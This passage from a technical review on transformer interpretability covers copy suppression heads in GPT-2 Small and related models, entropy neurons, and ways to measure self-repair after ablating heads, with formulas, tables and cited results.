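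1. **The QK part.** Rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them at $D$ just before L10H7. Keep the vectors for the top 5% and replace the others with their averages.
2. **The OV part.** From each vector that remains, keep only the component along the attended token's own unembedding direction $\hat u_S$, and only if that component is negative:

$$r_S \;\longrightarrow\; \min(0,\; r_S\cdot \hat u_S)\;\hat u_S$$

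In the proverb, at the word "and", this discards what the head writes specifically about other words and keeps what it writes about "love". It then keeps only the part of that output that directly lowers the logit of "love".

The next step is to compare the model's predictions before and after. If $\pi$ is the normal probability distribution over next tokens and $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ is the distribution after an ablation, the KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

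$$D = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\text{abl}}(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA, and again for a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. The share explained is then

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

This would be 0% if CSPA changed the predictions as much as removing the head's direct effect entirely, and 100% if it changed nothing.

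| Restriction on L10H7 | Share explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only: keep what it writes about strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| OV part only: keep the direct suppression of each attended token | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

The 76.9% therefore means that CSPA moved the model's predictions 23.1% as far as removing the head's direct effect did. It is a share of the head's influence on predictions, so it doesn't measure how often the head does copy suppression. CSPA preserved a larger share, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where removing the head's direct effect changed predictions the most.

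Most of the shortfall comes from the OV part, which alone loses 18.9%, compared with 4.8% for the QK part. One likely reason is that the OV part discards the suppression of related words. When the head attends to "prisons", CSPA keeps only the component along the direction for "prisons", though the head may lower "prison" even more.

The headline figure is less impressive than it sounds, partly because zero isn't a realistic baseline. The same kind of ablation often preserved more than 50% of the effect of other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 had the highest score.

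Second, the result depends on the measure. CSPA explained 82% when the average change in loss replaced KL divergence, but only 45% with the average absolute change in loss, which doesn't let increases and decreases cancel. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model already assigns a low probability, so it can miss cases where the head changes the probability of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct.

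Finally, CSPA uses the head's real attention shares. It checks that the head's important attention goes to strongly predicted tokens, but it doesn't predict how much attention each one gets.

### One rule behind several findings

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 and L11H10 oppose the right name in IOI sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the two negative heads attend to it and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only the negative heads' input from the name movers, which they replaced with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to the two names, so their extra attention to "Mary" had come from the name movers' prediction. The gap in attention between "Mary" and the first "John" was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

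The same rule covers anti-induction, where a head lowers the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In a text with "Barack Obama" near the start and "Barack" again later, induction heads predict "Obama". A copy suppression head then attends to the earlier "Obama" and lowers its logit. It doesn't have to detect the earlier "Barack", because the induction heads have already done that. This would explain why heads that strongly suppress names in IOI sentences also tend to suppress repeated random tokens.

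Copy suppression also explains the two heads' apparent preference for facts. On the false-statement prompts, Ortu and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the head contributions favouring the fact over the falsehood. Both heads attended mainly to the false word and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05. Neither specifically promoted the true word, whose logit in their outputs was below the average for their layers. Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Campregher and colleagues got nearly the same result by setting the heads' attention to the false word to zero, which reduced factual answers from 412 to 65 out of 10,000.

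Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, using a cleaner dataset after finding that GPT-2 could produce the right answer to only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

They also asked for the fact as a question, which prompted the model less strongly to repeat the false sentence. The same intervention then cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329 prompts. Factual answers rose by only about 600, however, and roughly 1,400 prompts now produced neither word. We would expect this from heads that remove a candidate without supplying a replacement.

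Someone who studied L10H7 only on names might have concluded that it tracks grammatical roles, or, if they used only false statements, that it checks facts. Testing a head on ordinary text, or at least on several unrelated tasks, is a good way to avoid mistaking a general rule for a task-specific one.

L11H10 follows the same rule as L10H7, though McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write in a blog post about the project that it does so "to a lesser extent". The post applies the 76.9% figure to both heads, but the paper reports it only for L10H7.

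L11H10 comes one layer after L10H7, so it has less left to suppress once L10H7 has lowered the prediction of "love", and it suppresses more if L10H7 is removed. This compensation is a simple form of self-repair. About half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss goes through L11H10. In one IOI experiment, the two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the removal of the name movers.

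### What else drives the head's attention

The weakest part of the explanation is the link between the model's prediction and the head's attention. The QK test gave L10H7 an artificial input containing only one token's unembedding direction, and showed that this direction is enough to make the head attend to the right token. In a real run, the residual stream contains much more, and the head might rely on other parts of it.

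McDougall and colleagues tested this by recomputing L10H7's attention to each token using only the part of the stream that lay along that token's unembedding direction. Even with the head's output unrestricted, this preserved only 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% under the looser QK filter. The figure rose to 61% when they included the directions of related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. Because the improvement came partly from fitted numbers, it is weaker evidence for the rule than a test that uses the weights alone.

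In the IOI task, the missing information comes from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. What they add to the stream is the main reason L10H7 attends to the right name more than the wrong one. McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's output into a part along the right name's unembedding direction and a part perpendicular to it, and found that the perpendicular part affected L10H7's attention slightly more. The name movers therefore control L10H7 partly through a signal that doesn't appear in the logit lens as a prediction of the name.

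They don't know what this signal represents, but they doubt that it reflects a separate function, because the perpendicular part tended to matter in the same cases as the prediction. The cases that the improved version got wrong also look like copy suppression that the test failed to detect. The improved version made large errors on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those the head was attending most to a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in normal text. The team suggested that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret, might help to identify the signal in future work.

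In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues say they were long convinced that the unembedding direction was the main input, because all their early experiments were consistent with that. Only the projection experiment showed otherwise. This kind of analysis should include such a test early, because reading the weights reveals only a head's possible triggers, and identifying the actual ones requires an intervention on real inputs.

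The explanation also doesn't predict when L10H7 will act or how strongly. Ordinary text contains many tokens that are both predicted and present, and the head suppresses some much more strongly than others. The strength of suppression needed to change an answer also varies. Campregher and colleagues reworded the false statement, the sentence to complete, or both. Multiplying the heads' attention by ten gave more factual answers than multiplying it by five when the statement and the sentence had the same structure, but fewer when their structures differed. The researchers suggest that matching sentences encourage more copying, which takes more suppression to overcome.

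### Copy suppression in other models

The 2023 version of the paper repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the model's three most negative heads on the IOI task, so the test can find copy suppression heads in a new model from its weights. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. Pythia was trained without dropout and has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so such heads can form without dropout or a shared matrix.

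Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that copy suppression can have the opposite effect on the IOI task in Pythia, where these heads help the model by making it less likely to predict the wrong name. They explain that both names are already strongly predicted by the time these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often in the prompt, such as "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Whether copy suppression helps or hurts can therefore depend on what the earlier layers predict.

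Their method may exaggerate the contrast. When they traced the circuit through training, they counted a head only if removing it made the model worse at the task, so they would have left out a copy suppression head that lowered the correct name's logit, as L10H7 does.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same effect in more detail. In each of three fully trained Pythia models, they replaced individual heads' outputs with their averages and picked the head whose replacement hurt IOI performance most. All three heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name and suppress that name.

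| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention | Output along the repeated name's direction | Change in logit difference when the head is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | −2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | −1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | −1.59 |

They then looked at saved copies of the models from early in training. For a while, all three models tended to rank the wrong name above the right one. Pythia-160M did worst after 2,000 training steps, when it ranked the right name higher only 31.7% of the time. Other heads were already copying the repeated name, but L8H9 gave its second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, L8H9 gave that mention 85% of its attention, and the model's accuracy was recovering.

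To test whether the suppressing head could cause the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its weights from the fully trained model into the early one and changed nothing else. In Pythia-160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between early and final performance. The early models already contained enough information for a trained suppressing head to use, although other parts still had to improve.

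These heads resemble L10H7, but the evidence that they do copy suppression is less complete. S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small also attend from the end of the sentence to the second mention, so the attention pattern alone isn't enough to show what a head does. The strong output against the name is better evidence, but a head that responds to repetition would give much the same results here as one that responds to predictions. A test like the one on L10H7's QK circuit could distinguish the two.

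Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order of development in two separately trained GPT-2 models, but the suppressing head differed between them. So an analyst can't assume that the head with the same number will have the same role in another training run, even when the architecture is the same.

Copy suppression is harder to find in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in both the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, most clearly L26H28 and L30H24. Their direct effects were much smaller than L10H7's, perhaps because larger models spread the computation over more heads. Some of these heads suppressed copying on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens, so copy suppression heads aren't always anti-induction heads. On the IOI task, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into a group that raised the right name and a group that lowered it, which suggests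 that these models solve the task differently from GPT-2 Small. The team found no other head that fitted the copy suppression rule as closely as L10H7.

Dotsinski and colleagues had similar trouble with Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off the one head that strongly favoured the false statement, and separately multiplied by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the fact. Both interventions raised the share of factual answers only slightly, from 15% to 22%. They couldn't explain why about half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer. The model may spread suppression across many heads, or the logit lens may not reveal the heads that matter.

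## Deciding whether a suppressive component is useful before removing it

Removing L10H7 raises the right name's score on the IOI task, so the head looks harmful there. On ordinary web text, however, McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's average loss rose when they removed what the head writes directly to the output.

A better score on one task after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head is a defect. Before removing it, an analyst should also check the loss on general text, performance on other tasks, and the entropy and calibration of the model's predictions.

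### Loss on general text and other tasks

The loss has to be averaged over many tokens, because even useful heads often make predictions worse. L10H7 made predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it made them better. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, did harm on most tokens but still lowered the average loss. Many examples of a head causing errors therefore don't rule out that the head is useful.

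An average over general text can also hide a failure on a particular task. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia-160M's loss on its training corpus fell from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although the model's IOI performance reached its worst point in that period. The list should therefore include other tasks. For example, the cancellers that Wang removed from Pythia-410M supported the right answer when the task was to give a word's opposite. For a head that suppresses copying, the other tasks should include some where repeating the prompt is correct. Campregher and colleagues needed such a test to find that the heads favouring facts over falsehoods would also suppress a true statement.

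### Entropy and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_t \pi(t)\log \pi(t)$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions with and without each head's direct output. Most heads lower the entropy, as one would expect of parts that narrow down the candidates. L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head. L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably, although L8H10 is one of the S-inhibition heads, which help on IOI.

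Raising entropy is only useful if the model was too sure of itself, so the next check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if tokens to which it gives a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time. A calibration curve plots how often tokens turn up against the probability the model gave them. McDougall and colleagues subtracted the perfect curve from the model's curve, then measured how closely the difference resembled that of a model that is always completely certain. One formula that fits their description is

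$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{\langle c - c_0,\; c_1 - c_0\rangle}{\langle c_1 - c_0,\; c_1 - c_0\rangle}$$

where $c$ is the model's curve, $c_0$ the perfect curve and $c_1$ the curve of the always-certain model. The angle brackets mean multiplying two curves point by point and adding up the results. The score is 1 for the always-certain model, 0 for a perfectly calibrated one, and negative for one that is underconfident overall. A score of 0 can also arise when a model is overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others, so it's worth looking at the curve as well.

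On this measure L10H7 lowers overconfidence, while most heads raise it. McDougall and colleagues write that removing the head's direct effect is enough to turn GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident, which conflicts with their own graph. Removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, and removing one that raises entropy should make its predictions sharper. Their sentence probably reverses the two states. The graph and the entropy result are consistent, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that L10H7 makes the model less confident, but anyone who needs the model's net calibration should recompute it.

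### Three theories of why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible reasons, which they label speculative.

**Limiting overconfidence.** Extra confidence lowers the loss slightly when the model is right and raises it much more when the model is wrong. Suppose a model raises its top candidate from 98% to 99%. If that candidate is correct, the loss falls by 0.01. If the correct token is another one, whose probability drops from 2% to 1%, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that suppresses the top candidate could therefore reduce the average loss. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but McDougall and colleagues point out that these effects could be incidental. A head that formed for some other reason would also reduce confidence if it lowered strong candidates.

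A suppressor can also make a model more confident. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in the lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers from the list and the other to suppress them. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and raised the entropy, which means the model was less confident without the suppressor. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads calibrate copying, lowering a model's confidence when it is often wrong and raising it when it is nearly always right. However, their two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressor, unlike L10H7, can't react to the copier's output.

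**Suppressing naive copying.** Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them. Early heads might learn this as a crude habit of repeating words, and negative heads might form to correct it. They would prevent mistakes such as completing the proverb as "All's fair in love and love". L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress function words such as "of" and "the", which also fits, since seeing "of" once is little evidence that it will come next. But this doesn't distinguish between the theories, because function words also tend to have short unembedding vectors, which may already make predictions of them less confident.

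A suppressive head could cancel a side effect of shared embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A token's starting vector stays in the residual stream, so it raises that token's own logit and pushes the model to repeat the token it has just read. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, all of which use one matrix for both steps. Sharing may make suppression stronger, but it can't be the only cause, because Pythia has separate matrices and still has negative heads, though weaker ones.

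The reason a head forms may also differ from the main way it helps the finished model. L10H7 could have started suppressing related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", long after it formed.

### Which comes first, copying or suppression

If negative heads form to correct naive copying, copying should appear before suppression or alongside it. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking this on saved copies of a model from different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin did much of this check for IOI in Pythia, but the heads they traced lower the wrong name's score and so help on the task, unlike L10H7.

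The early dip, in which these Pythia models preferred the wrong name, was deepest at step 2,000 in the 160M and 410M models and at step 1,000 in the 1B model. Nine other runs of the 160M model, with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders, all showed the dip too, so it wasn't an accident of one training run. Their accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%.

To find what caused the dip, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that were harmful at its lowest point. They selected them on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second set, fixed the list, and tested it on new names and templates. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. They then changed only the name that these heads read at the first mention of the subject. The heads'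 contribution shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

For suppression, they started with the suppressing head they had picked in each finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In the 160M model, the head's output along the repeated name's direction was −0.03 at the lowest point, −1.34 a thousand steps later and −6.22 at the end of training. Copying was therefore already active when this head was barely suppressing the name. This method could miss a different head that suppressed the name early in training and later stopped doing so.

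The list-sorting model developed in a similar order. Both heads began by copying. As training went on, one head copied a shrinking range of numbers and switched to suppression only at the end, while the other came to copy the whole range.

This order favours the naive-copying theory. Shared embeddings can't explain it, because Pythia has none. The overconfidence theory also fits poorly, at least on these prompts, because Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4% at its lowest point, far below the near-certainty the theory is about. But the model wasn't trained on IOI sentences, and the head may have formed in response to texts where copied tokens got much higher probabilities. The order also doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could have produced the same order, and that testing this would require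 changing how copying develops and seeing whether suppression changes too.

The history also shows that a judgment about whether a component is useful applies only to one stage of training. At the lowest point, replacing the 160M model's internal state at the repeated name's second mention raised the logit difference by 0.95, but in the finished model the same replacement lowered it by 4.12.

### Entropy neurons

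A model can also become less confident without lowering the logit of any particular candidate token. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but little direct effect on any token's logit. Earlier researchers called them entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work.

The explanation lies in the final normalisation. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix reads 768 directions of the residual stream, but about a dozen of them have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. If $r$ is the final stream and a neuron adds a vector $n$ for which $W_U n \approx 0$, the logits become

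$$\frac{W_U(r+n)}{\sigma(r+n)} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r+n)}\cdot\frac{W_U\, r}{\sigma(r)}$$

The added vector makes the residual stream larger, so the divisor $\sigma$ grows and all the logits shrink by the same factor. If $\sigma$ grows by half, logits of 6 and 3 become 4 and 2. The order stays the same, but the odds between the two tokens fall from about 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation twice, once with the LayerNorm scale $\sigma$ free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results barely differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing $\sigma$ removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The usual direct-effect measurement also holds $\sigma$ fixed, so these neurons would appear to do little. Measuring accuracy would also miss their effect, because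 they rarely change which token is ranked first. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer is one of the strongest. Stolfo and colleagues stopped it from rising above its average and compared the loss on each token with and without this limit. The neuron's normal activity slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The overconfidence theory is based on this trade-off, and the evidence for it is more direct for this neuron than for L10H7.

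The neuron is also active when the model is copying. When a 100-token passage appeared twice in a row, keeping the neuron's activation low during the repeat cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Its activation depended on the induction heads, and dropped nearly to its first-pass level when the researchers made three of them attend only to the start of the text. Confident copying can therefore trigger suppression of both the copied word and confidence in general.

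They also described token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia-410M reduces the model's confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The model apparently favours common tokens even more than their frequency justifies, which would explain this counterintuitive effect.

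In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, which should disable entropy neurons. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages had no effect on the loss. This model was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 rather than 2.86. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.

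Losing the entropy neurons may explain only part of this change. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large to have a single cause, since removing normalisation affects every other component. Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. That comparison does not show whether the neurons are equally active in both.

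### Heads whose removal helps

Some heads seem to cause errors that removing the heads can fix. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied problems that repeat a simple step many times, such as multiplying long numbers. Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and most of the additional errors fall into a few types. In one 50-step task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

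Li and colleagues zero-ablated each head at the points where these errors occurred. Removing any one of four heads (L0H0, L0H1, L0H7 or L13H14) raised the correct token's average probability by about 0.6. On new samples from two tasks, such removals corrected wrong predictions and preserved correct ones.

Three of the four heads are in the first layer, so they work very differently from L10H7. They influence what later heads write, and those later heads carry signals for both the right and the wrong token. Removing L0H7 strengthened the signal for the right token. A search by direct effect would probably miss heads like these.

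The resulting method doesn't delete any heads permanently. When the entropy of a prediction passes a threshold, a small model chooses three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method removes each of the three in turn and takes a majority vote on the next token. Average accuracy over seven tasks was:

| Model | Unchanged | Heads removed at uncertain tokens | Heads removed at known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
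| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The last column assumes that something else has already located the errors, so it shows what the method could achieve with a perfect detector.

Five of the seven tasks also supplied the examples for training the small model. Results were more mixed on the other two. At counting objects, for example, Phi-3 gained 14 points, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4 and Llama 3 8B lost 1. With 100 problems per task, changes of a few points could be chance. The choice of head seems to matter, because banning the model's first choice of token and sampling again barely helped on one task and clearly hurt performance on two others. These results support switching particular heads off at doubtful steps in long problems, but they don't show that the model would be better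 without those heads.

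## Measuring self-repair and separating its causes

Removing a component has two consequences. The model loses what the component wrote, and everything after the component responds to the change. Self-repair is the part of that response that makes up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda measure it for a single attention head by subtracting one change from another:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

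Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect of the ablation on the correct next token's logit, and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If nothing later in the model responded to the ablation, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation usually brings this to about zero, so $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same head could also give quite different results:

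| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the logit ends up higher than before |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Downstream breakage: later parts do worse without the head |

The sign of self-repair can only be interpreted alongside the sign of the head's direct effect. If a suppressive head has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Here the negative value means that later parts cancelled some of the gain, not that there was breakage.

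The result is also a net figure, so a value of zero could mean that equal amounts of repair and breakage cancelled out. It covers only direct effects. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the output mostly by influencing other heads, so the formula would count most of the damage from removing one as breakage. It couldn't detect whether another head had taken over that role. Rushing and Nanda describe their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation.

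### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a form of self-repair they named the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", that their 7-billion-parameter model could complete correctly. For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every layer on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer and measured all the direct effects again to see which later layers responded.

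In the examples McGrath and colleagues give, removing an important attention layer made one later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token, an effect the paper calls "erasure". Without the attention layer, they lowered it by less.

Suppose a model's output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component and $f$ is a later one that can respond to it. If $f$ is an eraser that always equals $-x$, the output is zero with or without $x$. If $f$ is a backup that is normally zero but supplies the missing value when $x$ is removed, the output keeps its normal value. The total effect of removing $x$ is zero in both cases, although $x$ never influenced the output in the first and normally supplied all of it in the second. The direct effect of $f$ in the intact model distinguishes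 the two cases, because it is negative for an eraser and about zero for a backup.

McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. The response was strongest for ablations in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. The 92% measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss the model recovered.

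The type of response also depended on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers did more of the compensating. When the ablation was at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The very first layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so this kind of repair had little to restore. The very last layers had few layers after them that could respond.

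The effect is puzzling because this model was trained without dropout and never loses a layer in normal use, so backups seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor models that still work when a component fails, but they didn't test this.

Further training can change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked L9H9, one of the name movers, while fine-tuning a model on IOI sentences. The head's self-repair grew steadily and then shifted abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads might explain the increase. This is an early observation from one head, and more repair doesn't necessarily mean that the model restores a larger share of the loss.

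### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether repair also occurs when the ablated component is smaller than a whole layer and the text is more typical than prompts about facts. They ablated every attention head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less, on average, than the head's direct effect. They found the same in models from the GPT-2 and Llama families.

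Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore compared models using the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed repair on these tokens, but the amount varied greatly within a layer. Repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable loss.

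In Pythia-410M, later components compensated on average for the ablation of heads L22H11 and L20H6, but the amount varied widely across 5,000 individual tokens. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect, and when it exceeded the direct effect, the model did better without the head. L20H14 often had a large direct effect, but this showed no clear relationship with the change in the logit after ablation.

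McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak relationships with whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had thought this might be because removing a layer is too drastic. The single-head results make that explanation less likely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that repair probably has no single mechanism and doesn't follow a simple rule such as "the model restores 70% of every late head". We therefore can't correct an individual measurement by adding back a standard percentage.

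### Normalisation

Pythia models run the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond when a head in the last layer is removed. Some last-layer heads in Pythia-1B still showed self-repair, which suggests that the normalisation is one of its causes.

The effect follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the unembedding direction of the correct token and $\sigma$ the divisor, so the logit is $r\cdot u/\sigma$. Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

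$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r+\Delta h)\cdot u}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma} + \frac{\Delta h\cdot u}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta DE_{\text{head}})$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

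The first term is the important one. If the divisor shrinks, it amplifies the whole existing logit, most of which came from other components.

If the logit is 15, the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Self-repair is −0.21 + 0.5 = 0.29. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component changes its output. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.225, so normalisation can also cause overcorrection.

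The effect is usually smaller on a logit difference, because the new divisor amplifies both logits. Suppose the wrong answer has a logit of 12 and the head doesn't affect it directly. After the ablation, the wrong answer's logit rises to 12.24 while the right answer's falls to 14.79. The margin drops from 3 to 2.55, a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is only 0.05. The same ablation can therefore show a lot of self-repair on a single logit but very little on a logit difference.

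The divisor tends to shrink because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. Removing one of them makes the stream shorter, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to make it longer again. The divisor tends to shrink more when the head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token. Using the top 2% of tokens therefore makes normalisation look more important than it is on typical text.

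The results also depend on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M's last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising it. In GPT-2 Small, they found that zero-ablating one last-layer head changed the divisor much more than the other two methods did, while all three methods had similar effects for another last-layer head.

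To isolate normalisation, an analyst can hold every later head and MLP at its output from the normal run and let only the divisor change. Repeating the ablation with the divisor held fixed as well shows the difference it makes. Rushing and Nanda found that the difference was significant. They also divided up the total repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta DE + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE + \text{normalisation}$$

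They measured the first two sums with the original divisor and attributed the remainder to normalisation.

This is the source of the widely quoted figure of 30%, which is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's discussion at one point calls it a share of the self-repair. For each token, the normalisation part was divided by the direct effect, and the result was clipped to between 0% and 100%. The average over tokens was around 30% in many layers.

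Capping the shares also affects their average. Two tokens with shares of −20% and +20% would average zero, but they average 10% once the negative value is set to zero. Without the caps, a few tokens with tiny direct effects produced such extreme values that the averages were useless. Rushing and Nanda note that an average of 30% could even mean that normalisation outweighs the direct effect on about 30% of tokens and does little on the rest. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

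Baroni and colleagues provide independent evidence that normalisation matters. They subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 Small's final stream and recomputed the logits. No other component could respond, so any gap between the measured effect and the usual direct-effect formula had to come from the normalisation divisor. The gap averaged 49% of the true effect, and it was zero in their version of the model without normalisation. This average doesn't account for the gap's direction, so it doesn't show how much of the gap was repair.

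Later studies gave normalisation a smaller role. In the IOI task, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation divisor couldn't change. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attributed to normalisation at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They measured a margin between true and false answers, for which the formula also predicts a smaller effect.

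### Erasure neurons

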